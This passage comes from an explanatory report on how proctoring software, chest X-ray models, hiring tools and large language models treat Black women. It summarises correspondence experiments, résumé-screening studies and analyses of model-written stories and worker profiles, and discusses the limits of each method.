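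The University of Denver's guide for instructors, *Inclusive Use of Proctoring Technology*, attributes proctoring software's trouble with darker skin mostly to lighting. The usual remedy is for the student to add a lamp. Yoder-Himes and colleagues object that darker-skinned students then learn, just before an exam, that the software treats them differently. Robin Pocornie, a Dutch student who brought a complaint over a rival product, made a similar objection, which Proctorio quotes in its *Response to RTL Nieuws*. Relying on a lamp also means the student has to make up for a weakness in a product the university chose.

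The team did not collect information on what instructors did with the flags. According to the university's records, the software was never the main evidence in a report of cheating and was supporting evidence in only three cases. Instructors said informally that they often relied on such software but rarely reported the students. The study is good evidence that the software placed some students under more suspicion than others, but it does not show that anyone lost marks.

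### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

Researchers have also used real patients' hospital records to test software that reads chest X-rays. The tests took place later and did not affect anyone's treatment.

These studies focus on underdiagnosis, in which the software labels an ill patient healthy. If 100 Black women have something wrong on their X-rays and the software marks 30 of them "no finding", the underdiagnosis rate is 30%. A hospital that used the software to decide whom to see first could send those 30 women to the back of the queue.

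Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three American collections with about 707,000 images in total. Only one collection, from a Boston hospital, recorded patients' race. In that collection, the models missed illness more often in women than in men, and more often in Black and Hispanic patients than in white ones. Rates of missed illness were also high among patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The bias persisted among Black women, though the paper gives their rates only in a chart. Rates were often higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups, but they were not consistently highest in the smallest subgroups.

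The groups with more missed illnesses also had fewer false alarms. The researchers argue that random error would have raised both, so the models must have been skewed towards labelling these patients healthy. Age could be one cause of this skew. Illness was much rarer among patients under 20, and a model that has learned this will need stronger signs before it labels a young patient ill. If the Black women in the records were younger than the white women, age could explain part of the gap between them.

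Whether women or men appear disadvantaged also depends on the measure. The models missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men. But among patients the models labelled healthy, men were more likely to be ill, so a "no finding" result was less reliable for them.

By 2025 researchers were testing vision-language models, which learn by matching X-rays with doctors' reports on them. A researcher gives the model an X-ray and two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which sentence fits the X-ray better. The training images do not need disease labels, so in theory the model has less chance to pick up the biases of human labellers.

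Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a model called CheXzero on five collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On the Boston images, it missed illness more often in women, in Black patients and in those aged 18 to 40. The rate rose substantially for Black women, but the paper gives the rates for Black women only in charts. The gap between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 was about 20 points.

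The team also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford. The model was at least as accurate as the radiologists on three conditions, including fluid around the lungs. But for each condition, its gap in missed diagnoses between Black women and white men was significantly larger than theirs. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could therefore make care less equal by replacing its radiologists' readings with the model's.

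That comparison includes very few Black women. Black patients account for about 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection, and women for about 41%. If the 666 test images have the same mix, about 15 show Black women, and only those with the relevant condition count towards a rate of missed diagnoses. The paper reports a *p*-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰ for one of these gaps, which is far too small for so few patients. The calculation may have treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as separate observations. The Boston results, from more than 55,000 images of Black patients, are stronger evidence of a racial gap, but they include no comparison with radiologists.

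Learning from reports instead of labels did not reliably reduce the bias. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model on images from the Boston hospital that supplied its training data, but generally larger gaps on images from elsewhere.

One possible cause is that models can detect a patient's race and sex. Information inside CheXzero identified Black women from their X-rays with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologists did little better than chance at judging race. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that models that were better at predicting demographic traits also had larger gaps in accuracy. These models may be using race and sex as a shortcut, predicting that a patient is healthy because similar patients usually were. The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since the same differences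 in the training images could make race easier to detect and illness harder.

### Why the records seldom settle the cause

Outcome records lack the controlled comparison of a correspondence experiment. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports such an experiment on 286 published cases. The researchers gave each case eight combinations of race and sex and collected 123,552 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy was significantly lower for one racial group in ten instances, four of which involved Black patients. An even split among the four racial groups would give each two or three, so this is weak evidence of a particular bias against Black patients. All ten arose with two of the prompting methods, and none appeared when the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step.

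Nobody can run this experiment on the hiring records, because the games contained no name or photograph to change. Black women may have scored lower on some games because they had older phones or more interruptions. The tool was also trained on 50 employees who served as models of success, and if most were white men, it could have treated habits of play common among them as signs of talent. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell which signals were relevant to it. They could find adverse impact without that measure, but they would need it to show that the tool rejected better-qualified Black women.

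In medicine, the record of who was ill can be wrong. For most of the X-rays, software extracted the diagnosis from a doctor's report. Suppose 100 Black women are ill, doctors notice the illness in 80, and the model finds it in 60 of those 80 but in none of the other 20. Measured against the doctors' reports, the model missed 20 of 80 cases, or 25%, but it actually missed 40 of 100, or 40%. Bias among doctors can therefore hide bias in the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that their labels may contain such bias and that the extraction software may work less well for some groups.

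Missing information about race and gender is a more basic obstacle. Three of the five X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues studied did not record race, so the team could not use them to measure results for Black women. In the hiring data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded gender. The hiring researchers could test only about 660 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black women. They expect they undercounted the harm, since positions with too little data dropped out of the analysis. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about race and gender, so no one could check the positions of an employer that refused.

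## Experiments that change only the name or stated identity

A correspondence experiment can show whether a name or another sign of identity affected a decision, because nothing else differs between the two cases. The hiring records could not show why a model rejected a Black woman. Social scientists have long used these experiments to study employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that invented applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than those with Black-sounding names.

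The method suits language models because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times. In one prompt from *What's in a Name?* by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), first released in 2024, a user writes, "I want to buy a bicycle from Lakisha Washington," and asks what initial offer to make. A second prompt changes only the seller's name, to Emily Becker. Both prompts include instructions to reply with only a number and to give a best guess. A single pair is weak evidence because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, but chance differences average out over many runs and many names.

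### What to offer for a used bicycle

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko used names to signal race because OpenAI's GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated the person's race. They chose 40 first names, ten each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. These were the names that Americans in an earlier survey had most consistently linked to one race, and the researchers added the surname Washington or Becker. They wrote 42 prompt templates, covering 14 situations at three levels of detail. The situations included buying a car, predicting an election and setting a starting salary. They ran each template 100 times for every name on a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which produced 168,000 answers.

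The average offers for the bicycle were:

| Details in the prompt | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $61 | $86 | $81 | $226 |
| Make, model and year | $336 | $340 | $332 | $351 |
| The same, plus a guide price of $500 | $393 | $394 | $394 | $396 |

When given no details, GPT-4 suggested offering $226 to white men, $86 to Black men, $81 to white women and $61 to Black women. The offer to Black women was the lowest, but the interaction effect is positive (+$120) because the gap between Black and white people was $20 among women and $140 among men. If the penalties for race and gender had added up, the offer to Black women would have been below zero.

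Averaged across every scenario except sports, the names of Black women had by far the worst results, and one or two unusual names did not account for this. The other models the team tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, showed the same broad pattern. The team left sports out of the average because it had designed those prompts to draw out stereotypes that favour Black athletes, and GPT-4 did rank Black players higher in basketball.

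The results behind the average varied considerably between prompts. Black women received the lowest offer in three of the nine prompts about buying something, in one case by a single dollar. Black men received the lowest offers for a car when the prompt gave no details. Starting salaries were even more mixed. For a lawyer with a stated number of years' experience, GPT-4 suggested $64,370 for Black women and $71,715 for white men. For a software developer with no details, it suggested slightly more for Black women than for white men, and the most for Black men.

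A low offer disadvantages the seller, who may never learn that the buyer consulted a chatbot. But an opening offer only starts a negotiation, and the experiment did not follow any sale to its end.

### Why a number closed the gap

When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 could base its estimate of the value only on the seller's name. Salinas and colleagues chose the scenario to bring out assumptions about wealth. A model that links white men with money may assume that Matthew Becker is selling an expensive bicycle and Lakisha Washington a cheap one. Naming the make and model cut the price gap between Black women and white men from $165 to $15. With a guide price of $500, GPT-4 no longer needed to estimate the value, and it suggested about 79% of that price for everyone.

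Adding detail to the prompt did not always reduce the disparity. When the prompt described a house in Austin, Texas but gave no price, GPT-4 suggested about $27,000 less for Black sellers than for white ones, a gap that did not appear without the description. Some answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

To reduce disparities, a number in the prompt must also bear directly on the estimate requested. In a prompt about a city council election, GPT-4 put every subgroup's chance of winning at 43% or 44%. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the estimates became 45% for Black women and 53% for white women. The model still had to estimate the chance of winning because a fundraising total doesn't indicate a probability the way a guide price indicates what to offer.

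A used bicycle with no description is an extreme case, since most people asking for such advice would say what they are buying. Including a suitable number in the prompt can also introduce unfairness. Telling GPT-4 a lawyer's previous salary nearly equalised the offers, with Black women receiving the highest. But an offer based on previous salary will carry forward any underpayment by a Black woman's last employer.

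### Black men at the bottom

Résumé experiments have produced a different order. Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) gives the full results of the study in which Black men's names did worst. Wilson and Caliskan treated hiring as a search, using embedding models, which are language models built to compare texts. An embedding model turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, and the closer two lists are, the better the match. Wilson and Caliskan took the closest 10% of résumés for each job and checked whether some groups appeared more often than others. They repeated each comparison with three models and nine occupations, giving 27 tests per comparison.

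White names came out ahead in 85.1% of the tests for race and Black names in 8.6%. Splitting the groups by gender changes the picture:

| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% |

In the remaining tests the difference was not statistically significant. Black women did better than Black men in 18 of the 27 tests and worse in four. This fits the subordinate male target hypothesis, under which racial discrimination falls mainly on men. Wilson and Caliskan tested only pairs that shared a race or a gender, so they did not compare Black women with white men.

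The percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. When Wilson and Caliskan pooled the races, men's names did better than women's in 51.9% of tests and worse in 11.1%, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that neither Black men nor white men had an advantage over women of their own race.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) tested the chatbot GPT-3.5 by having it score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly drew the education, experience, skills and name on each résumé. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower.

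If the effects of race and gender had simply added up, Black women would have scored 0.080 points below white men. They scored 0.459 points above that prediction. Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.074 points below white applicants because Black men scored lower than white men, Black women scored higher than white women, and the two gaps largely cancelled out.

VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, extends the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men below white men.

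Those two studies used résumés assembled for research. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues instead used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked eight models how strongly they would recommend hiring the applicant. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants.

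The district's diverse population might have led a model to favour minority teachers. To check, the team replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5 produced much the same gaps. The main results give race and gender separately, so they do not show whether Black women gained more or less than other groups.

### Realistic prompts and newer models

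Some earlier studies had found that telling a model to ignore race and gender removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's. They added a company's name and location, text about its culture from its careers page, and in some prompts a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models with downloadable weights.

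The gaps were minimal with simple prompts, but with the added details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though every prompt warned against bias. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. When asked for reasons, the models gave neutral ones, so an employer reading them would not have noticed the bias.

The researchers also removed the names and added a college affiliation. Résumés mentioning Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, got different results from those mentioning Georgetown or Emory. Morehouse is a men's college, so that part of the test provides little evidence about Black women.

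In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model a real job posting and an invented candidate's profile, and asked for a yes or no on a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, and for men 1.92 points more often than for women. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two did so marginally, and four showed no clear gap in either direction. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in a small Llama model from 2024. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women.

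Of the four models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap on race or gender. Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 favoured Black names by 0.67, 1.04 and 1.60 points respectively.

Most newer models favour both Black people and women, but it does not follow that Black women now do best of all. Gao and colleagues do not give a separate rate for Black women, and nor do the main results of Karvonen and Marks. Pooled results can differ from those for women alone. GPT-3.5 scored Black applicants slightly lower than white applicants overall, but scored Black women higher than white women.

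A gap in favour of men can also reappear when the task changes. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert trained in fairness. The average estimate was higher for men than for women in every model, role and racial group, including the Black group. The overall gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. Gaps between racial groups varied from model to model.

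Keita and colleagues had changed the descriptive words as well as the name, using words such as "decisive" in men's versions and "empathetic" in women's. A follow-up with 300 Black and white résumés tested these changes separately. For the ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models, but not in GPT-4o-mini. The words used for men raised it in all four. A woman could therefore lose money because her résumé describes her in words conventionally used for women, even if the software ignores her name.

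### Why the results clash

One possible explanation is the difference in method, because an embedding model measures similarity while a chatbot generates an assessment. The three models that Wilson and Caliskan used were built from a model trained only to predict text, then trained largely to match documents. They may not have had the training that discourages chatbots from giving prejudiced answers. The chatbots also mostly assessed one candidate at a time, while a search compares résumés with each other. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that models which pass explicit tests of prejudice still show stereotypes when they compare two people. But none of the experiments described so far used both methods on the same names and résumés, so they don't test this explanation.

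Wilson and Caliskan's results show that the method cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the names reversed the outcome. In their main test, the white names were much more common than the Black names. When they instead used white names that were about as rare as the Black names, Black names came out ahead in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%.

That is direct evidence that the choice of names matters, but it doesn't settle which version is the fairer test. The first resembles a real pile of applications, in which Emily is a more familiar name than Latisha, while the second comes closer to isolating race, because a model may handle any rare name differently. An applicant named Latisha has reason to care about the first result whether it was caused by race or by the rarity of her name. Wilson and Caliskan reported the reversal only for race as a whole, so it does not show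 whether Black women would still be favored over Black men.

Studies have also tested the effect of the task directly. Salinas and colleagues used the same names and model throughout, and their results ranged from large gaps against Black women to small ones in their favour. Karvonen and Marks kept the résumés the same and produced gaps by adding details about the employer. Results also differ by task across studies. Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model accepted women 2.12 points more often than men, while the follow-up by Keita and colleagues found that a related DeepSeek model estimated salaries 1.47% higher for men's names. A screening tool could therefore invite more women to interview and then recommend paying them less.

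Newer models do seem to behave differently from the oldest one, but age explains less than it first appears to. Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023, so they could not separate its age from its other peculiarities. It said yes to 91% of candidates in the race test, for instance, while the later models said yes to between 13% and 78%. GPT-3.5 has also given contradictory results:

| Study | Task for GPT-3.5 | Gender | Race |
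|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score a résumé | Women higher | Black women higher than white women, Black men lower than white men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate an applicant for a teaching job | Women higher | Minority applicants higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a phone interview | Men higher | White applicants higher |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men higher | Many gaps, in no single direction |

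OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so the studies may have tested different versions, but that cannot explain all of the contradictions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies that tested the same dated version, where one found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found none.

The remaining possible explanation is that post-training overcorrects. If training meant to prevent discriminatory answers rewards a model for favourable answers about Black people and women, without teaching it to treat equal cases equally, the model could come to favour them. An and colleagues, Gaebler and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues all raise some version of this idea. Gao and colleagues add that OpenAI's models moved from favouring white names to favouring Black ones and then to no clear gap, as if the company had overshot and then corrected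 itself. Other developers' models fit this pattern less well. GLM-5.1, the newest of the 14 models, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

A direct test of overcorrection would run the same résumés through a model before and after post-training, which none of these three teams did. Overcorrection would also have to explain why GPT-4's bicycle offers disadvantaged Black women even though the model had been through post-training. Developers may have concentrated on obvious cases such as hiring decisions and overlooked questions about second-hand goods, but that is a guess.

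Experiments have directly confirmed two of the five explanations, the task and the choice of names. The evidence on age is suggestive. Search-style ranking and overcorrection are plausible, but these studies did not test them.

### What else a name reveals

Keita and colleagues note that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race and gender. Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. Laurie suggests an older woman than Katelyn, and both are on the list of white women's names that Salinas and colleagues used. If GPT-4 offered Lakisha Washington less because her name suggested a low income, the result would be partly about class.

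This matters for explaining the gap, but she gets the lower offer either way. Salinas and colleagues therefore interpret their findings as evidence of what US law calls disparate impact, in which a practice hurts one group more than another, and not as proof that the model responds to race itself. They add that some people might consider such a difference justified, for example if a model gave more cautious investment advice to people whose names suggest that they have less money.

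Researchers can reduce the uncertainty. Gao and colleagues stated the same age in both profiles of each pair. Using more names also helps, because a few unusual names then have less effect on the results. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses the 100 most popular names for each subgroup, ten times as many as Salinas and colleagues used.

Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' internal activity. They recorded this activity as a model read about Black people and about white people, and treated the average difference as a "direction" for race. As the model read each résumé, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed below 2.5 points.

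The researchers found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios, so quirks of the résumés are unlikely to explain the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that the gaps depended on something the models associate with race and gender. It cannot rule out class as part of the explanation, because a model that associates Black people with poverty may store some of that association along the same direction. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which a company that rents a chatbot from another firm does not usually have.

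A name test can also miss discrimination that does not depend on names. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real teaching applications, the differences in outcomes between groups hardly changed, and models could still often infer race and gender from what was left. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Passing a name test would not be enough to refute such claims.

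An average gap of zero can also hide individual decisions that depend on a name. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés, changing only the applicant's name. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the sentence judging the applicant's fit varied slightly with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, some decisions changed with the name, but no group consistently lost. In such a system, a Black woman or a white man could miss a job because of their name, and an audit that compares group averages would not detect it.

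### When a small gap matters

A difference of 0.379 points on a 100-point scale is negligible for most applicants. GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so an average gap of that size is equivalent to raising the scores of about 76 in every 1,000 Black women by five points and leaving the rest unchanged. If an employer interviews only people who score 80 or more, the extra five points help only a woman who moves from 75 to 80.

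An and colleagues calculated that about 35% of all applicants scored 80 or more. Compared with similar white men, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to reach 80, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. If 1,000 people from each subgroup applied and 350 of the white men reached 80, so would 367 Black women, 364 white women and 336 Black men. The rate for Black men would be 92% of the rate for Black women, so the tool would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

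The bias might not change any decision for a single employer with 50 applicants, but VoxDev estimates that differences of this size, applied to entry-level jobs across the United States, could affect about 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men. The estimate assumes that employers across the country use similar scores and a similar cut-off, so it is a projection rather than a count of people already affected.

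An employer can also change which group appears to be ahead by moving the cut-off one point. In the original teaching applications, before Gaebler and colleagues altered any names, GPT-3.5 gave its top rating of 5 to a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of white ones. At a cut-off of 4, white applicants were ahead, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal. These estimates are imprecise, and the applicants may have differed in their qualifications.

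## Analyses of stories and character descriptions written by language models

In the name experiments, researchers asked a model for a price, a score or a decision. Researchers also study the stories and character sketches that models write, which don't require the model to judge anyone. A story has no correct answer, so they count the kinds of characters that appear, the roles they play and the words that describe them.

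### Half a million very short stories

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories between August and November 2023 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2, none of which is a current model. Each prompt asked for a story of up to 100 words about Americans at school, at work or in a close relationship, and none mentioned race or gender.

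Shieh and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 50 situations. For science class, the neutral prompt describes a student who excels, and the other describes a star student who mentors a struggling one. In other situations, the second prompt has a doctor treating a patient or someone paying the bill for a romantic partner. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times. A two-page version of the study, published at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, refers readers to the 2024 text for the full results.

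The team trained a version of GPT-3.5 to pick out each character's name and gendered words, which it did with about 98% precision. They inferred gender from pronouns and words such as "sister". They estimated race from first names, using data on 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. About 73% of the voters named Jamal were Black, so each Jamal in a story counted as 0.73 of a Black character.

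This avoids forcing every name into one race, but a name can suggest a different race in a story than it does among Florida voters. Most Florida voters named Pierre or Akira are Black, but a struggling student named Akira in a story may well be Japanese. Some of the characters counted as Black were therefore probably not written as Black.

### Who appears and who needs help

The team measured omission in the neutral stories by dividing a group's share of characters by its share of the US population. A ratio below 1 means the group is under-represented. White people were 58.9% of the population but 84.1% of the characters in PaLM 2's relationship stories, a ratio of 1.43. For the other racial groups, the median ratio across the five models ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Black people were 13.6% of the population, so ratios in that range would make them 3% to 9% of characters.

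The subordination ratio is a group's share of the characters who need help, divided by its share of those who give it. It can also be calculated for a single name. In the classroom stories, characters named Jamal were the struggling student 211 times and the star student 40 times, a ratio of 5.3.

The effect of gender varied by setting. White women were typically four times as common among star students as among struggling ones, while at work white men were the group most consistently in charge. The effect of race was more uniform. The team calculated ratios for Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern men and women in each model and setting, giving more weight to distinctive names than a simple count would. Characters from these groups were more common in the role needing help in 104 of 120 combinations. White characters were more common in that role in one of 30.

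The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. *Laissez-Faire Harms* emphasises ratios in the hundreds and thousands, which arise when a group almost never appears in the helping role. PaLM 2 wrote eight stories in which a character named Keisha needed help and none in which she gave it, so calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. Researchers avoid this by adding a small amount to each count. Adding one gives a ratio of 9, and adding a half gives 17.

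### One star student called Amari

The team also listed the nine most common names in each model that belong mostly to Black voters. These are the counts for women's names on those lists, with Jamal and Sarah for comparison:

| Name | Neutral stories | Giving help | Needing help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 3 |
| Lizzie | 15 | 20 | 9 |
| Jada | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Aisha | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Keisha | 0 | 0 | 8 |
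| Nia | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Tamika | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Jamal | 13 | 51 | 401 |
| Sarah | 33,943 | 29,819 | 18,695 |

Amari is the main exception. She is the star student in 1,251 stories, all written by PaLM 2, and the mentor in about 8% of that model's stories about a star student helping a struggling one. Including her reverses the result for the seven women's names combined. Their subordination ratio is 1.5 without her and 0.04 with her, and the lower figure would suggest that the models strongly favoured Black women as helpers.

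The main finding is that Black women other than Amari rarely appear. Aisha, Keisha, Nia and Tamika appear a total of 34 times in half a million stories, needing help each time and never giving it. Jamal appears far more often, usually as the person in need. This pattern fits the theory of intersectional invisibility, although the evidence is limited to distinctive names.

In one story about Jamal, written by Claude, he is an unemployed father of three, and a social worker called Sara arranges his groceries and his children's meals. The story includes nothing he does for himself. Shieh and colleagues call this the "white savior" stereotype, in which a person of colour's troubles serve to show a white person's goodness.

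*The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examines three girls' names from the 150,000 classroom stories in detail: Maria, Sarah and Priya. Maria was the struggling student in about 93% of her stories. The study does not analyse any Black girl's name, although Amari, the one Black girl whom a model wrote about often, appears in these stories about twenty times as often as Priya. The team was looking for the most harmful stories, and Amari's success would have complicated their findings.

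### When praise is a stereotype

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) examined how language models describe characters, which counting roles does not show. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people of a stated race and gender, then searched for words that distinguished the descriptions of each group.

The method starts from an idea in linguistics called markedness. Speakers tend to leave a default group unlabelled and to label everyone else, as when people say "a doctor" for a man and "a woman doctor" for a woman. To find the words that mark Black women, the researchers compared descriptions of them with descriptions of the default groups, white people and men. The basic quantity in such a comparison is:

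**log (the word's rate for Black women ÷ its rate for the comparison group)**

Suppose "resilient" appears 30 times per 10,000 words about Black women and 6 times per 10,000 words about white people. The ratio is 5, and the word's score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.6. A word equally common in both sets scores zero. Rare words can get high scores by chance, so researchers need a statistical test to decide which differences to keep. This method doesn't require a list of offensive words beforehand, so it can pick up words of praise as well.

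A test for insults would not flag words such as "strong" and "resilient", but they fit the stereotype of the strong Black woman. "Resilient" implies that a woman has overcome hardships, even if the prompt asked only for a description. A single such description may be accurate, and many Black women would be happy to use the word about themselves. It becomes a stereotype when a model keeps choosing the word for Black women and seldom for anyone else.

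Praise for one quality can also replace mention of others. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, suggest that "inspiring" may replace "reliable". They tested their method on Spanish-language descriptions of disabled people, but the point also applies to a reference letter that calls a Black woman resilient and never mentions that she is good at her job.

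To test whether the models only repeat how people write, Cheng and colleagues compared the models' descriptions with descriptions people had written from the same prompts. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes. This result is from 2023 and does not establish how current models behave.

A related problem is sameness, since stories about Black women could all be flattering and still tell the same story. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, had ChatGPT write texts about groups defined by both race and gender, and compared how similar the texts about each group were. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of variety in model output, reports that texts about minority identities are more predictable.

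### Profiles of workers in 41 occupations

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, first released in October 2025, asked for profiles of American workers. They covered 41 occupations with GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, requesting a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography each time. Because the models stated each person's race and gender, the researchers did not have to infer them from names. They compared well over a million profiles with US labour statistics for 2023.

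The results for a typical occupation, in percentage points above or below the real workforce, were:

| Model | Women | Black workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | about −11 |
| DeepSeek | +9.1 | about −11 |
| Mistral | +6.9 | about −11 |
| Gemini | −7.6 | about −11 |

Three of the four language models overrepresented women and underrepresented Black people. The figures for women are less certain. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in reality, yet the statistical model estimated a shortfall of women in Gemini's typical occupation. The pooled estimate for all four language models was also a shortfall, of 6.1 points, although three of them had a surplus. A simple average across occupations gave a modest surplus of women.

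The researchers did not calculate whether Black women were over- or under-represented, because the labour tables they used give race and gender separately. But the share of profiles describing Black women cannot exceed the share describing Black people. In an occupation where about 11% of real workers are Black, the pooled estimate implies that only about 0.3% of the profiles were of Black people, so the models would be under-representing Black women if they held even 1% of the real jobs. The extra women in the profiles must mostly belong to other groups. This reasoning applies to a typical occupation, but not to the few, such as security guard and bus driver, where GPT-4 did produce Black workers.

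The shortfall of Black workers seems to come from models repeating the same answer. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, and Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. A model that keeps returning the most likely worker will leave out any group that is seldom the most likely, even if that group is common in real life. The shortfall does not come from a general preference for white people, because white workers were also under-represented, by about 31 points on average, while Hispanic and Asian workers were over-represented by 17 and 12 points.

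*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of this narrowing to post-training, which can reduce the variety of a model's output. Safety measures may also contribute. In *We Don’t Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found that stories in Swedish and English often presented dominant identities as the default, and that safety features could treat discussion of identity as inappropriate. If a model avoids mentioning race, readers may assume that its characters are white.

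Language models do not overrepresent women in all kinds of writing. University of Washington researchers tested six leading models on children's stories about animals and found almost no female characters, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Children's Stories Have a 'Neutrality' Problem* (2026) puts the female share at 2% and the use of gender-neutral terms at 57%.

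### What share would be fair?

Researchers have not agreed on a baseline for how often Black characters should appear in stories. Novelists are not obliged to match the census, and a story with one character cannot reflect the makeup of a population. Suppose 5% of the characters in stories about software developers are Black, and the same is true of stories about social workers. Dividing that figure by the Black share of the whole population gives a ratio of 0.37 for both occupations. Dividing it by the Black share of workers in each occupation gives 0.88 for developers (5.7% Black) and 0.18 for social workers (27.3% Black). Liu and colleagues found that some earlier studies of erasure did not state their baseline.

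Shieh and colleagues defend the census as a minimum standard for representation. They argue that comparing fictional developers with real ones would excuse a model for repeating the results of unequal schooling and hiring, while comparing them with the census shows how far the stories fall short of reflecting the whole country. Giving neglected groups more space in fiction would mean exceeding their census share. Van der Linden and colleagues use labour statistics but describe them as a record of current conditions, not an ideal, because a model that matched them could make existing inequality look natural.

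Stories written by models can also be compared with human writing. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) proposes comparing a model's sitcom plots with a large collection of Netflix sitcoms to see whether the model's leading characters vary less. But a model whose characters vary as much as television's could still leave out the Black women whom television leaves out.

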